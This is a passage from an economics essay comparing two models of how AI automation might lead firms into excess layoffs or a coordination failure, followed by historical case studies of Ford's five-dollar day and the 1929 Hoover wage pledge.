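The tax also takes more from the firms than it gives them. Each pays 0.30 on 35 percent of its tasks, or 0.105, which turns a profit of 0.0613 into a loss of 0.0438. They are better off than in the trap only if the government refunds the money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would prefer that the government spend it on laid-off workers, for example on retraining. In the worked example, that would leave firms with less profit than in the trap, even after workers spent half the money in the sector. Successful retraining could change that over time by shrinking ℓ. But even firms that fully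 understood the model would have good reason to oppose this version of the tax.

### When keeping staff sustains itself

Other assumptions about how firms earn money give a more hopeful result. In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) model law practices, architects, accountants and similar firms in one region. All of them already use AI, and each decides whether to keep a full team of specialists working with it or let it take over part of the team's work. A full team improves the service, so the firm can charge more and pays the AI supplier a smaller share of each dollar of sales. But salaries are due even when business is slow, while AI fees rise and fall with orders, so a full team pays off only if there is enough business.

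This example uses invented numbers. AI fees take 20 cents of each dollar of sales at a firm with a full team and 50 cents at an automated firm. A full team is paid 40 and an automated firm's smaller team 20. Customers outside the region spend 50 at each firm, and all the firms' staff spend half their pay on these local services. Sales per firm are therefore 50 + 20 = 70 if every firm keeps its team and 50 + 10 = 60 if every firm automates. The region has so many firms that one firm's decision does not affect total sales.

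| What the other firms do | Sales per firm | Profit with a full team | Profit if automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their teams | 70 | 16 | 15 |
| Automate | 60 | 8 | 10 |

Each firm earns more by doing what the others do, whether that is keeping a full team or automating. Both outcomes are stable, which makes this a coordination game. Every firm earns 16 if all keep their teams and 10 if all automate, but a firm that rebuilt its team alone after the others had automated would drop from 10 to 8. If the share of firms keeping their teams is above the tipping point of two-thirds, the rest do best to keep theirs too.

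In the version of the model where firms reorganise at different times, each firm has to guess what the market will look like until its next chance to reorganise. With the same number of surviving teams, firms rebuild if they expect sales to recover and automate if they expect sales to shrink. A convincing public commitment could therefore bring about the recovery it promised, and once most firms had acted on it, none would gain by going back on it.

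When expectations alone are not enough, Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms pay those that keep their teams. Suppose only a tenth of the firms in the example still have full teams. A full team then earns 1.7 less than automating. If each automated firm paid 0.17, each firm with a team would receive 1.53, and the two amounts together would close the gap. Banerjee and Wang set the payment higher than this minimum, to match everything that a team's spending adds to other firms' income. The government puts in no money, and the payments stop once all the teams are back, because keeping a team is then profitable without them. California and China already do something similar with carmakers, requiring those that sell too few electric cars to buy credits from those that sell more.

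Rebuilding is not always worth the expense, since firms have to find and train new people. Banerjee and Wang find that the best policy is to rebuild if enough teams survive, let firms finish automating if too few do, and keep things as they are in between. When profits fluctuate and firms can reorganise often, improvements in what AI can do without supervision can lead all firms to automate, even though they would still earn more if they all kept their teams.

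The example also shows how easily one game turns into the other. If customers outside the region spend 46 at each firm instead of 50, each firm's sales are 66 even when every firm keeps its team. A firm that keeps its full team then earns 12.8 and one that automates earns 13, so each firm automates whatever the others do. They all end up earning 8, which is the layoff trap again. Banerjee and Wang treat the trap as the case in which workers' spending is too weak to make keeping a full team worthwhile.

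### Where the two games come from

Both models build on *Industrialization and the Big Push* (1989) by Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, which formalised an argument about poor countries that the economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan made in 1943. A modern factory in a poor country may lose money because too few people can afford what it makes. But if many factories open at once and pay good wages, each factory's workers can buy what the others make, and all the factories can make money. Banerjee and Wang model the reverse, in which firms that shed their teams shrink one another's markets until no team can cover its cost.

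Russell Cooper and Andrew John had supplied the general theory a year earlier in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*. They distinguished the effect of one firm's decision on other firms' profits, which they called a spillover, from its effect on what those firms would do best to choose. Spillovers are enough to make the outcome bad for everybody, but there can be several stable outcomes only if firms gain more from an action when others are taking it too.

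In the layoff trap, rivals' layoffs affect a firm only through the spillover. A firm saves 0.7 on its next automated task whether or not its rivals have kept their staff, because wages are a cost per task and the firm sells the same amount either way. In Banerjee and Wang's model, a team is a fixed cost that a firm spreads over its sales, so rivals' layoffs make the team harder to afford. Which model fits depends on the work. Call-centre staff who handle one query at a time are close to a cost per task. A law firm's partners and specialists are more like a fixed cost, and clients may pay extra for them.

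In the layoff trap model, local ownership narrows the gap between what firms do and what would be best for them as a group, because local owners spend some of the savings in the sector. But in Banerjee and Wang's model, it can widen the range of conditions in which firms may get stuck, because automated firms send more of each dollar to an AI supplier outside the region, whoever owns them.

### How well the trap stands up

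In the abstract of their March paper, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas wrote that wage adjustment and free entry "cannot eliminate" the excess layoffs and that "only" a tax could. In August, the writer Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, quoted a version that had dropped "only" but kept "cannot". He read the paper as a restatement of Marx's idea that competition forces each firm to do what damages them all. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are more cautious in the discussion at the end of the March paper, where they write that the effect may be too small to detect if laid-off workers find new jobs as fast as AI displaces them. They present the trap as a weakness in the economy, not a crisis that has already begun.

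A lot therefore depends on how much income laid-off workers recover. If they soon earn as much as before, ℓ is zero and firms automate as much as is best for them as a group. If AI leads them to better-paid jobs, ℓ is negative and firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that workers in past mass layoffs lost a lot of income for a long time, which is good evidence that ℓ is usually positive. It doesn't show that ℓ is as large as 0.35, and a central bank that keeps employment high would reduce ℓ.

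Another objection is that owners will spend what their firms save. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) estimates that a dollar of capitalised AI profits adds about 1.6 cents a year to consumption. Share ownership is very concentrated in the United States, where the richest 1 percent held about half of all corporate shares and mutual funds in late 2025, and the bottom half of households held 1.1 percent. But capitalised profits are the value that investors put on all future profits. If investors pay $20 for each dollar of yearly profit, that dollar adds 32 cents a year to consumption (20 × 1.6 cents), which is a much larger effect.

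Even if owners spend some of their profits in the sector, the trap barely changes. In the worked example, if they spent 32 percent of their profits there, firms would automate 63 percent of their tasks instead of 65, and the joint optimum would stay at 35 percent. Owners' spending is spread across all seven firms, so it hardly changes what one firm gains or loses from its own decision.

The payments to AI suppliers may matter more. Both models treat this money as lost, which is reasonable for a town or region that buys AI from somewhere else. In a country with its own AI developers, some of it returns as salaries, dividends and equipment orders, and other firms there gain sales.

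Falling prices also weaken the claim that everybody loses in the layoff trap. The essay *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* criticises a similar forecast, a spiral of layoffs and falling spending with "no natural brake". It argues that prices are the brake, because when supply goes up, prices fall and people buy more. In the layoff trap, prices already fall far enough for firms to sell everything they make, so falling prices do not restore their profits. But customers get the same goods for less money, and workers who keep their jobs at the old wage can buy more than before. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas similarly concede that, with more productive AI, measuring welfare in money understates what people gain in goods.

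In their March paper, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose testing for the problem by looking for industries where profits fall while firms lay off large numbers of people. They argue that ordinary models of competition predict higher profits from a cheaper technology. They acknowledge that layoffs have not yet been large or fast enough to produce such a fall in profits. Falling profits would not be conclusive, since firms in a competitive industry often pass their savings on to customers.

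### What to look for in past pledges

The two games predict that a voluntary pledge to keep up wages or jobs will fail in different ways. In the layoff trap, keeping the pledge costs a firm the same however many others keep it. Firms may sign for other reasons, such as good publicity or official favour, and should drop out one by one as those reasons wear off. In the coordination game, the pledge should hold without any pressure while most firms keep to it, then collapse quickly once too many have left. What firms did after officials stopped pressing is therefore better evidence of which game they were in than what they did while officials were watching.

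A slump makes both kinds of pledge harder to keep. In Banerjee and Wang's model, a modest fall in outside spending is enough to make cutting costs each firm's best choice, even if all the others hold back. Governments are most likely to ask firms for restraint in a slump, so a pledge that failed then might have held in better times.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model also predicts more restraint where firms are few, but only if workers buy a lot of what those firms make. Suppose three carmakers face the same costs as in the worked example, and workers spend 5 percent of their income on cars. Each carmaker then loses about 0.012 in sales per automated task and saves 0.7. It would automate 69 percent of its tasks, compared with 70 percent if it ignored its workers' spending. A large retailer whose staff shop in its stores, or the main employer in a remote town, would have more reason to hold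 back.

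## Did Henry Ford raise wages to create customers?

Henry Ford is the employer most famous for raising wages to create customers, although carmakers have little to gain from their own workers' spending. In January 1914 he doubled his minimum pay to five dollars a day, and many people still believe he did it so that his workers could afford a Ford. The story is in the headline of a Barron's article by Pringle (2026), *Henry Ford Upped Wages So Workers Became Consumers. The Rest Is History*.

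### The five-dollar day

On 5 January 1914 the Ford Motor Company announced that it would shorten the working day from nine hours to eight and raise the lowest daily pay from about $2.34 to $5. The increase was a bonus on top of the existing wage. *Ford's Five-Dollar Day*, from the museum The Henry Ford, gives the example of a man on $2.30 a day who received a further $2.70 if he met the company's requirements. The company called this a share of its profits, so it could stop paying the bonus if profits fell. At first it committed itself for only a year.

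*Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (Raff and Summers, 1986) describes who qualified for the bonus. It went to men over 22, and to younger men who were married or supporting relatives. From that autumn they also needed six months' service. The company excluded women, reasoning that they did not usually head families. A new Sociological Department sent 150 inspectors into workers' homes, and a man could lose his bonus for heavy drinking, gambling, an untidy house or failing to save regularly. He got all of it back if he reformed within thirty days. By the middle of 1916 about 90 percent of the men qualified, apparently not counting newcomers.

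The company expected the wage scheme to cost $10 million in 1914, about half its forecast profit. Ford owned 58.5 percent of the shares and could have adopted it for his own reasons, but the other shareholders, some of whom were willing to sue him, raised no serious objection.

### What the company got in return

In 1908 Ford Motor Company had 450 employees, many of them craftsmen who fitted cars together from parts made elsewhere. Five years later it had about 14,000, and most of them repeated one small task that a newcomer could learn in minutes. One worker said that another 86 days of putting on Nut No. 86 would land him in the local asylum. By January 1914 the moving assembly line had cut the time to build a car from 12½ hours to 93 minutes, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Why Did Henry Ford Double His Minimum Wage?* (2014).

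Raff and Summers report that turnover at Ford reached 370 percent in 1913, when 200 percent was common in Detroit. The company had to hire 50,448 men that year to keep an average workforce of 13,623. Most of those who left stopped turning up without resigning, and the company struck them off after five days. On an average day a tenth of the workforce was absent.

Ford already had reason to think that higher pay would help. Percival Perry, who ran his Manchester factory, had doubled wages there to three pounds a week and got much more work in return, and he told Ford this in 1912. In October 1913 the company raised wages in Detroit by 15 percent and stopped foremen from firing men at will. Turnover fell that month but seems to have risen sharply again in November and December. The company announced the five-dollar day in January, and a week later some 12,000 job-seekers crowded round the factory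 in freezing weather until the police turned a fire hose on them.

| | 1913 | 1914 | 1915 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average workforce | 13,623 | 12,115 | 18,028 |
| Workers leaving | 50,448 | 6,508 | 2,931 |
| Turnover | 370% | 54% | 16% |
| Company profit | $27.1 million | $31.8 million | $40.3 million |
| Price of a Model T | $600 | $550 | $490 |

Absence fell from 10 percent to 2.5 percent between October 1913 and October 1914. Raff and Summers estimate that output per worker rose 40 to 70 percent above its previous trend. Even so, John Lee, the personnel manager, calculated that labour costs had risen by 35 percent, while pay had risen by 105 percent. American Heritage's *1914 seventy five years ago* puts the actual cost of the raise at about half the expected $10 million.

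Raff and Summers conclude that the case strongly supports the theory of efficiency wages. They have more trouble explaining how the raise paid for itself. The company was installing assembly lines at the same time, which would have raised output per worker anyway. Detroit was also sliding into a recession, when men hold on to their jobs. Raff thought the recession alone might account for up to half of the fall in turnover.

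Lower turnover did not save much money either, because the jobs were so easy to learn. Raff and Summers consider a week's pay, or $30, an accurate or generous estimate of the cost of replacing a man. At that figure, the fall in turnover saved about 16 cents per worker per day, or roughly 6 percent of a $2.66 raise. The most favourable figures they could find bring this to 19 percent. They add that constant departures probably had other costs, such as leaving the factory short-handed without warning.

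Attracting better recruits can't explain the raise, since the company preferred men without experience. Getting more effort from workers is a more plausible explanation. One foreman recalled managers saying that men on twice the wages should do twice the work, so he and his colleagues ran the lines faster. But in the usual theory, a firm pays extra to deter slacking that it can't easily see, and it is easy to see when a man falls behind on an assembly line.

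Raff (1988), in *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford*, went further and rejected the efficiency-wage explanations as implausible. He preferred rent-sharing, in which a very profitable firm gives its workers part of the profit because they could otherwise threaten that profit. Ford had filled his factory with machines that could make only Model T parts, including one that drilled 45 holes in an engine block. If the men slowed down together, this expensive equipment stood idle. A share of the profits secured their cooperation, and Raff notes that less skilled men got proportionately larger raises, as his theory would predict.

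The disagreement matters less here than it does to labour economists, because Ford's own company got the benefit whether he was paying for effort or for labour peace.

### Could Ford's workers have bought enough cars?

If the raise had worked as the popular story has it, and all 14,000 workers had bought a new Model T every year, the company's sales would have risen by $7.7 million at $550 a car. That is less than the $10 million cost of the raise, even if the cars had cost nothing to make. At the next year's price of $490, sales would have risen by only $6.9 million.

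The number of workers is uncertain, though. Pringle quotes a Detroit Free Press headline in which 26,500 employees share the $10 million. That figure may include people at branches outside Detroit. If all of them had bought cars, sales would have risen by more than the raise cost. So the comparison has to use profit, and Raff and Summers report that the company earned 31 cents on each dollar of sales before the raise.

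| Workers buying a $550 car every year | Extra sales | Extra profit at 31 percent | Cost of the raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 | $7.7 million | $2.4 million | $10 million |
| 26,500 | $14.6 million | $4.5 million | $10 million |

The company probably made more profit on an extra car than on the average one, since it already had the factory. But even at twice the average profit, it would have made only $9 million on 26,500 cars.

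Workers don't each buy a new car every year. In a Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) survey of the living standards of Ford's Detroit employees, published in 1930, 47 of 100 families had a car of any kind, after more than fifteen years of high wages. The Ford effect, which d'Aspremont and colleagues named after Henry Ford, was tiny at his own company. If the workers of 1914 had spent a tenth of their raise on new Fords, the company would have gained $1 million in sales and $310,000 in profit, or about 3 cents for each dollar of the raise.

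The free-market Adam Smith Institute's *On Henry Ford and his $5 a day* also argues that Ford's sales did not depend on his workers, comparing about 14,000 workers with yearly sales of about 170,000 cars. Growth in sales did not depend on them either. By Ford's own figures, production rose from about 248,000 cars in 1913–14 to 308,000 in 1914–15. Even if every one of the 14,000 had bought one of the extra 60,000 cars, the company would have had to find other buyers for about three-quarters of them. It had also just cut the price by $60.

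### When the demand argument appeared

The reasons Ford gave in January 1914 were about work and jobs. *Henry Ford's Five-Dollar Day* (Matouschek and Klopfenstein 2023) describes him watching the crowd of applicants on the morning after the announcement and telling a reporter, "We wanted to give employment to more men." A few days later he told journalists in New York that he did not believe in charity. The writer Garet Garrett, who interviewed him at length about the company's changes, remembered another reason in an account he did not publish until 1952. Ford told him that he was buying better work, and that a floor sweeper who cared about his job could save five dollars a day by picking up small tools.

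Ford made the demand argument in his 1922 book with Samuel Crowther, writing that "our own sales depend in a measure upon the wages we pay" (quoted in Taylor and Selgin's 1999 *By Our Bootstraps*). He reasoned that well-paid workers would bring prosperity to shopkeepers and other manufacturers, who would then buy cars. Taylor and Selgin contrast this with the efficiency argument and think that Ford's later explanations relied on purchasing power. But Ford also called the five-dollar day "one of the finest cost cutting moves we ever made" in the 1922 book, so he was using both arguments by then.

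By 1926 Ford was explaining the raise of 1914 mainly by its effect on demand. In *Today and Tomorrow*, Ford (1926) dated the company's real progress from that raise and wrote, "One's own employees ought to be one's own best customers." He called this the wage motive. In the next chapter, however, he considered a firm that saves a dollar on making each product. If the firm added the dollar to wages, he wrote, "there would have been no change in the volume of business". If it took the dollar off the price, more people would buy, and wages could rise as the business grew. On that reasoning, a firm creates customers by cutting prices, as Ford had done every year from 1910 to 1917.

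The economist Taylor (2003), by contrast, argues in *Did Henry Ford Mean to Pay Efficiency Wages?* that Ford's main motive was a belief that higher wages would raise total demand, though Taylor considers that belief a fallacy. Taylor's 1999 paper with Selgin left the motive for 1914 open, and the statements by Ford in it date from 1922 and 1926. The idea was available in 1914, when the economist Hartley Withers published a version of it. But none of these accounts includes a statement by Ford from January 1914 that mentions his workers as customers.

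The scheme's rules also fit poorly with the idea that Ford raised wages to create customers. A company that wanted its workers to spend would probably not have threatened to withhold their bonus for failing to save. It would also have had no reason to exclude women, who could be customers too, or to care whether a man bathed.

Ford's managers seem to have seen high wages mainly as an investment. In 1928 Perry asked Ford's son Edsel for permission to cut pay in Manchester, and according to Raff he began his argument with, "High wages are a sound investment on our part, but". Raff took this for a ritual bow to company doctrine. If so, that doctrine was about returns to the company.

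Ford may have half believed in 1914 that good wages were good for trade. He liked to talk about sharing with the working man, and the raise also rewarded him with worldwide fame. But all the evidence that he raised wages to create demand comes from years later, after the policy had succeeded.

### Why other carmakers were slow to follow

If Ford's aim was to raise spending across the country, he needed other employers to raise wages too. Taylor and Selgin quote Withers, who had thought that shareholders in every industry would gain if all workers earned more, but that "every company or firm would naturally wait for others to begin".

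Ford's competitors did wait to raise their own wages. The treasurer of another Detroit car company told a newspaper in January 1914 that Ford could employ only so many men, and that the rest would have to work elsewhere at the prevailing wage. The raise made hiring easier for these firms, because thousands of men moved to Detroit hoping for a job at Ford and most did not get one. The earliest widespread wage rises that Raff found in the city's car industry came with orders for the First World War, and he doubted that they had anything to do with Ford's example. *The new industrial revolution and wages*, a book of the period, calls Ford the pioneer of high wages but adds that industry in general took years to accept his view.

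Raff and Summers cite the historian John Rae, who found that other carmakers adopted Ford's high wages as they adopted his production methods. By 1928, before the industry had a strong union, its wages were almost 40 percent above those in the rest of manufacturing. It looks as if these firms raised wages to solve the same labour problems Ford had. If they had done so to create customers, they would have had no reason to wait until they adopted the assembly line, and employers in other industries should have raised pay as well.

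The argument that higher wages create customers spread more easily than Ford's wage did. In 1923 the New England businessman Edward Filene cited Ford's success when he called for a legal minimum wage, which would have meant that employers did not have to wait for each other to raise pay. William Foster and Waddill Catchings, who blamed slumps on workers' lack of money, gave Ford a chapter in their 1927 book *Business Without a Buyer*. They complained that Ford's profits were too high, since by their theory profits left workers unable to buy everything they had made.

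### From seven dollars to less than five

Ford did not protect his workers' purchasing power when prices rose. He raised the daily minimum wage to six dollars around the end of the First World War, but by 1919, judging from the price index that Raff and Summers use, workers needed more than nine dollars to buy what five had bought in 1914. A 1922 magazine article in Teaching American History's *Henry Ford’s Five-Day Week* reports that when the company adopted a 40-hour week, it kept the six-dollar minimum for existing workers and started new ones at five. If the existing workers had previously worked six days, their minimum weekly pay fell from $36 to $30.

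The best case for Ford as a defender of total spending is the raise of December 1929, when the company lifted its minimum from six dollars a day to seven just after industrialists had met President Hoover at the White House. The Manawatu Times' *Ford's Workers Now on Seven Dollars a Day* (1929) put the cost at $20 million a year. This time, demand was part of the public argument. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Higher Wages* (1929), the industrialists had agreed not to cut wages and Ford had said that wages must go up, at a time when people feared that cuts would reduce what the average family bought. The company's private reasons for raising pay in 1914 had also weakened, because workers were becoming easier to find and keep as the slump began. Ford did more than officials had asked, which was only that employers avoid cuts.

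The seven-dollar minimum lasted 23 months. The company went back to six dollars on 29 October 1931, as the Rotorua Morning Post's *Wage Cuts* (1931) reported. It had also been laying men off, and the daily minimum did not help them. In March 1932 between 3,000 and 5,000 unemployed workers and supporters marched on Ford's River Rouge plant. Reuther Library's *Ford Hunger March* lists their demands, which included relief and medical care for the workers Ford had dismissed.

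Two years later Ford announced that he would restore prosperity with a minimum wage of five dollars a day. The Wairarapa Age's *Restoring Prosperity* (1934) reported that the new minimum affected 47,000 of the company's 100,000 employees, so nearly half had been earning less than the minimum he had set twenty years before.

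## Did employers keep the wage pledge they gave President Hoover in 1929?

Shortly before Henry Ford raised his minimum wage to seven dollars a day in December 1929, he and some twenty other large employers promised President Herbert Hoover that they would not start cutting wages. One reason they gave was that wages kept up the country's spending. This is the closest case on record to firms holding back a cost cut together in order to protect demand. Most of the big manufacturers kept to the letter of the promise for almost two years, but economists still dispute whether the promise was the reason.

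### The high-wage doctrine

Hoover was appealing to a belief that had spread among American employers during the 1920s, which economists now call the high-wage doctrine. Its supporters believed that higher wage rates give workers more to spend, so firms sell more and hire more, and that cutting wages in a slump deepens it. William Foster and Waddill Catchings, its best-known popularisers, wrote in 1925 that a fall of about $10 billion in people's incomes was enough to keep the slump of 1920–21 going, whatever had started it.

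Employers had cut wages quickly in 1921. Taylor and Selgin report that average hourly pay in 25 manufacturing industries fell from just over 60 cents in December 1920 to 48.6 cents a year later. Even *The Nation*, a magazine friendly to labour, defended the cuts. U.S. Steel lowered its rate for common labour from 50.6 cents to 30. Kaufman's *Wage Theory, New Deal Labor Policy, and the Great Depression* quotes a steel trade paper that praised the industry's "great progress" in bringing wages down.

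Many employers later decided that the general wage cuts had been a mistake. In 1927 the National Industrial Conference Board, an employers' research body, concluded that they had paralysed the home market. Taylor and Selgin credit the economic historian Anthony O'Brien with showing that by the mid-1920s many employers had publicly announced that they would not cut wages in the next downturn. O'Brien (1989), in *A Behavioral Explanation for Nominal Wage Rigidity During the Great Depression*, argues that firms had changed their rules for adjusting wages when sales fell, and that this explains why manufacturing wages held steady for the first two years after 1929.

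The slump of 1920–21 was doubtful evidence that wage cuts make a slump worse. Unemployment was back to its earlier level by the middle of 1922, after the wage cuts, and Taylor and Selgin think the cuts helped the recovery and employers were wrong to see them as part of the problem.

The doctrine also gave no single firm a reason to act on it. The economist Paul Douglas wrote in 1928 that it would be "suicidal" for one business or industry to raise wages in the hope of a larger market. Another economist, J. K. Macmillan, used the word "shysters" for firms that benefited from other firms' high wages without paying high wages themselves.

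The Marxist writer Lewis Corey doubted that employers had ever followed the high-wage doctrine. In *The Policy of High Wages*, he remarked that almost everybody in the 1920s believed they had, despite the available facts. Figures cited by Ohanian (2009), in *What – or Who – Started the Great Depression?*, support him. Over the decade union wages rose by about 40 percent and non-union wages by about 6 percent, and most big manufacturers had no unions. Any support these employers gave to high wages was mainly a promise not to cut them.

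### What the employers promised

Hoover called the employers to the White House on 21 November 1929, a month after the stock market crash. They included the heads of U.S. Steel, General Motors, Ford, General Electric, Du Pont and AT&T. The official account, published with Hoover's *Telegram Inviting Industry and Labor Leaders to Conferences at the White House* (1929), counts 22 business leaders, while *Hoover's Truce* (Rose 2010) lists 23. The employers authorised Hoover to say that they would "not initiate any movement for wage reduction" and that they recommended that the whole country do the same. Apart from the human considerations, they believed that "the consuming power of the country will thereby be maintained".

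The employers therefore gave demand as a reason on the day they made the decision, which Ford had not done in 1914. But demand was not the only reason. That afternoon union leaders promised Hoover that they would start no new campaigns for higher wages, and the White House said both promises were meant to prevent conflicts that would interrupt work. TIME magazine reported the outcome as a bargain in which the industrialists would not cut wages if labour did not ask for more. The economist Irving Fisher, in *The Stock Market Crash – and After* (1930), approved of the plan but did not expect it to increase purchasing power. He saw its aim as preventing a fall in purchasing power caused by a serious stoppage in industry.

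The wording left the employers a lot of room. Each spoke only for himself and promised not to *initiate* wage cuts, which left open whether he would follow a rival's cuts. The promise had no end date, and it covered wages but not employment or hours.

On 5 December Hoover repeated his request to more than 400 business leaders, mostly company executives and heads of trade associations. In his *Remarks to a Chamber of Commerce Conference on the Mobilization of Business* (1929), he called this a request for cooperation, not "dictation or interference by the Government." No law punished a firm that refused. The conference set up a 140-member committee to coordinate the industries and report on what they did.

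Hoover spent more of that speech on construction than on wages. He wanted firms to bring forward building and repairs so that this work would employ people laid off by other industries. In Kalecki's terms this was the more direct remedy, since investment adds to firms' combined profits whatever happens to wages.

According to the announcements collected in Hoover's *The President's News Conference* (1929), electricity, gas and street-railway companies planned to spend $1.4 billion on construction in 1930, $110 million more than in 1929, plus $410 million on maintenance. The railways reported a $1.25 billion capital programme, up 38 percent on the year before, with $674 million of it still unspent.

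Firms had planned most of this before Hoover asked. The electricity companies said their plans for 1930 were complete and they had already placed many of the orders. The railways described their programme as "already arranged for" and saw no reason to reduce it. Such a promise becomes expensive only when business gets worse. Kuehn (2011), in *Hoover and Wages in the Depression*, notes that Hoover asked businesses to maintain investment and employment as well as wages, and that investment and employment fell short quarter after quarter for the rest of his term.

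### When the firms cut wages

To find out whether the promise changed anything, the economist Jonathan Rose searched newspapers, magazines and annual reports for when each firm first cut its hourly wages. He found dates for about half of the firms represented at the November meeting. The table shows the firms for which he also found a date in the previous slump.

| Firm | First cut in the 1920–21 slump | First cut after the pledge |
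|---|---|---|
| American Radiator | January 1921 | May 1931 |
| U.S. Steel | May 1921 | October 1931 |
| Bethlehem Steel | January 1921 | October 1931 |
| Jones and Laughlin Steel | February 1921 | October 1931 |
| Standard Oil of New Jersey | February 1921 | October 1931 |
| International Harvester | March 1921 | October 1931 |
| Du Pont | September 1921 | November 1931 |
| Westinghouse | February 1921 | January 1932 |
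| Sears Roebuck | March 1921 | February 1932 |
| General Electric | February 1921 | March 1932 |

Of the firms that met Hoover, only American Radiator cut wages before October 1931, 26 months after the economy peaked. In the 1920–21 slump, most of them had cut wages within about 14 months of the peak. But firms that never met Hoover also waited longer than they had in 1921, so the comparison does not show how much the meeting mattered. Rose adds that wages may have fallen unusually fast in 1921 because a wartime boom had just ended.

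A better comparison is with other large firms over the same period. Rose found the dates of the first wage cuts at 56 of the 200 largest industrial companies. Those that had not attended the November meeting first cut wages around July 1931, on average. Those that had attended waited almost three months longer, a difference too large to put down to chance.

But steelmakers and electrical firms may have had their own reasons to wait, and those industries were well represented at the White House. When Rose compared firms only with others in the same industry, the estimated delay was still about 2.9 months, but the estimate became so imprecise that the true figure could be zero or half a year. Four companies that had attended neither conference cut wages very early in 1930. Leaving them out reduced the estimate to 1.3 months, or to about half a month when firms were compared within industries.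 That is a severe test, because a pledge may work by preventing early cuts.

Economists have read Rose's results in opposite ways. Kuehn writes that the difference "disappears" once Rose controls for industry and size. That is an overstatement, because the estimate stayed the same and only became less precise. Taylor and Xue (2024), in *An Industry-Level Panel Analysis of Vedder and Gallaway's Adjusted Real Wage Model*, cite Rose as some evidence that the firms and industries at the conferences held out longer before cutting wages. Rose's results are compatible with either a modest delay at a few famous companies or no delay.

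Rose found no evidence that the December conference delayed wage cuts. He used the membership of the trade associations that attended to estimate the share of each industry's firms represented there, and measured how long it took for wage cuts to reach 1 percent of the industry's workers. Across about 40 industries, those with a larger share of firms represented held wages no longer than the rest, and most of the estimates suggest that they cut slightly sooner.

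Neither test could detect an effect that all firms shared, because comparing firms with one another shows only how they differ. The conferences were front-page news, so employers who had not been invited could still read that General Motors and U.S. Steel had promised not to cut wages. Rose thinks Hoover may have delayed wage cuts throughout the economy until the spring of 1931, but comparisons between firms could not show this.

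### Fewer hours and fewer jobs

Average hourly pay in manufacturing was 59.3 cents in October 1929 and 59.1 cents in September 1930. In August 1931 it was only 3 percent lower than at the crash, while prices had fallen 15 percent. These averages may understate wage cuts, because firms tend to dismiss their lowest-paid workers first, which raises the average pay of those who remain. But according to a union report that Ohanian quotes, only seven firms in a hundred cut wages during 1930.

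Firms saved on labour in other ways. Ohanian calculates that between late 1929 and September 1931, manufacturers cut employment by about 30 percent and the working week by about 20 percent, reducing total paid hours by more than 40 percent. According to Rose, weekly earnings in May 1931 were 88 percent of their 1929 level, not counting people who had lost their jobs.

By these figures, the pledge protected little of workers' spending. If manufacturers bought 40 percent fewer hours at a rate 3 percent lower, their payroll fell by about 42 percent. With the same cut in hours and a rate 10 percent lower, it would have fallen by 46 percent. Holding the hourly rate therefore preserved about 4 percent of the original payroll, or less if lower wages would have saved some jobs. Because prices had fallen, the remaining payroll could still buy about two-thirds of what it had bought before.

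Walter Teagle of Standard Oil of New Jersey said in 1931 that his company had kept its base wage rate but reduced weekly earnings through part-time work. TIME reported that the railways kept their wage promise for almost two years. By then, the New York Central's workforce had fallen to 115,000, from 170,061 in December 1929. The pledge did not cover dismissed workers, who spent less than those who took a 10 percent pay cut.

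Some firms also got around the promise less openly. They could dismiss a worker and rehire him for a lower-paid job, or keep the rate for each job and change who did it. Labour's sympathisers noticed, and in November 1930 Alfred Bernheim wrote in *The Nation* that it was "an absurd bit of romancing" to claim that employers had maintained wages.

Rose concludes that the pledge probably applied only to hourly rates from the start. Firms were openly cutting hours, and Hoover did not object and sometimes encouraged it, because shorter hours spread the work among more people. The pledge therefore only required a firm to keep paying the old rate for the labour it still wanted. This was costly when its prices were falling, but much less costly than keeping staff it did not need.

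### The steel cut of September 1931

Smaller companies and those that had not attended the November 1929 meeting cut wages first. Pacific Mills, one of the three largest textile firms, did so in January 1930, and the other two followed in May and July 1931. On average, firms with fewer than 10,000 employees made their first cut in May or June 1931, and larger firms in November 1931.

When a congressman from Rhode Island complained in July 1931 that the textile mills were breaking the agreement, the Secretary of Commerce, Robert Lamont, replied in a letter that the government could not interfere and that nobody from the textile industry had attended the White House meeting. Hoover's *White House Statement on the Maintenance of Wage Levels* (1931), issued the day after the letter appeared, insisted that the policy of advocating steady wages had not changed. The committee of 140 had already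 disbanded in May.

Hoover could not have enforced the pledge. Kuehn notes that the federal government collected little wage data then, so it had no systematic way to check what firms were paying. The press checked instead, but it focused mostly on the largest manufacturers. Firms in less prominent industries could cut wages without being reported.

U.S. Steel was the most closely watched company. Late in 1930, its president, James Farrell, said for TIME's *Business Wage Symposium* that he had told another steel man, "Oh no, wages in the steel industry are not coming down". But according to TIME, the company's finance committee, not Farrell, decided the matter. Its chairman, Myron Taylor, had represented U.S. Steel at the White House in 1929.

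On 22 September 1931 U.S. Steel and Bethlehem Steel announced wage cuts of about 10 percent, with U.S. Steel's to start on 1 October. The New Zealand Herald's *Wages Reduced* (1931) reported that the two cuts affected 281,000 people and that the Secretaries of Commerce and Labor both disapproved. Smaller steel firms followed, and The Spectator's *American Wages* (1931) expected a million workers in the steel trade to lose pay. General Motors cut salaries by 10 to 20 percent, and Ford gave up his seven-dollar daily minimum wage at the end of October. U.S. Steel later cut wages by another 15 percent. TIME's *Wages of Steel* put the total reduction at 23.5 percent from a basic rate of 44 cents an hour, with most of the men also on short shifts.

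Of the twelve wage cuts with known dates by companies at the November 1929 meeting, six came in October 1931 and two the next month. This bunching fits a coordination game, in which firms hold out while the others do and cut together once a leader cuts. But industrial production had been falling faster since the spring, which could also explain the bunching because it gave all these firms the same reason to cut at the same time. The smaller firms, which abandoned the pledge one by one over more than a year, behaved more like players in the layoff trap.

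Either way, employers stopped holding wages up once the largest firms cut theirs. By June 1933 average hourly earnings in factories had fallen to 45 cents, 23.7 percent below their 1929 level, according to Dighe's *Efficiency Wages, Insiders and Outsiders, and the Great Depression*. The total fall was larger than in 1921, though it came much later in the downturn.

### Why employers made the promise

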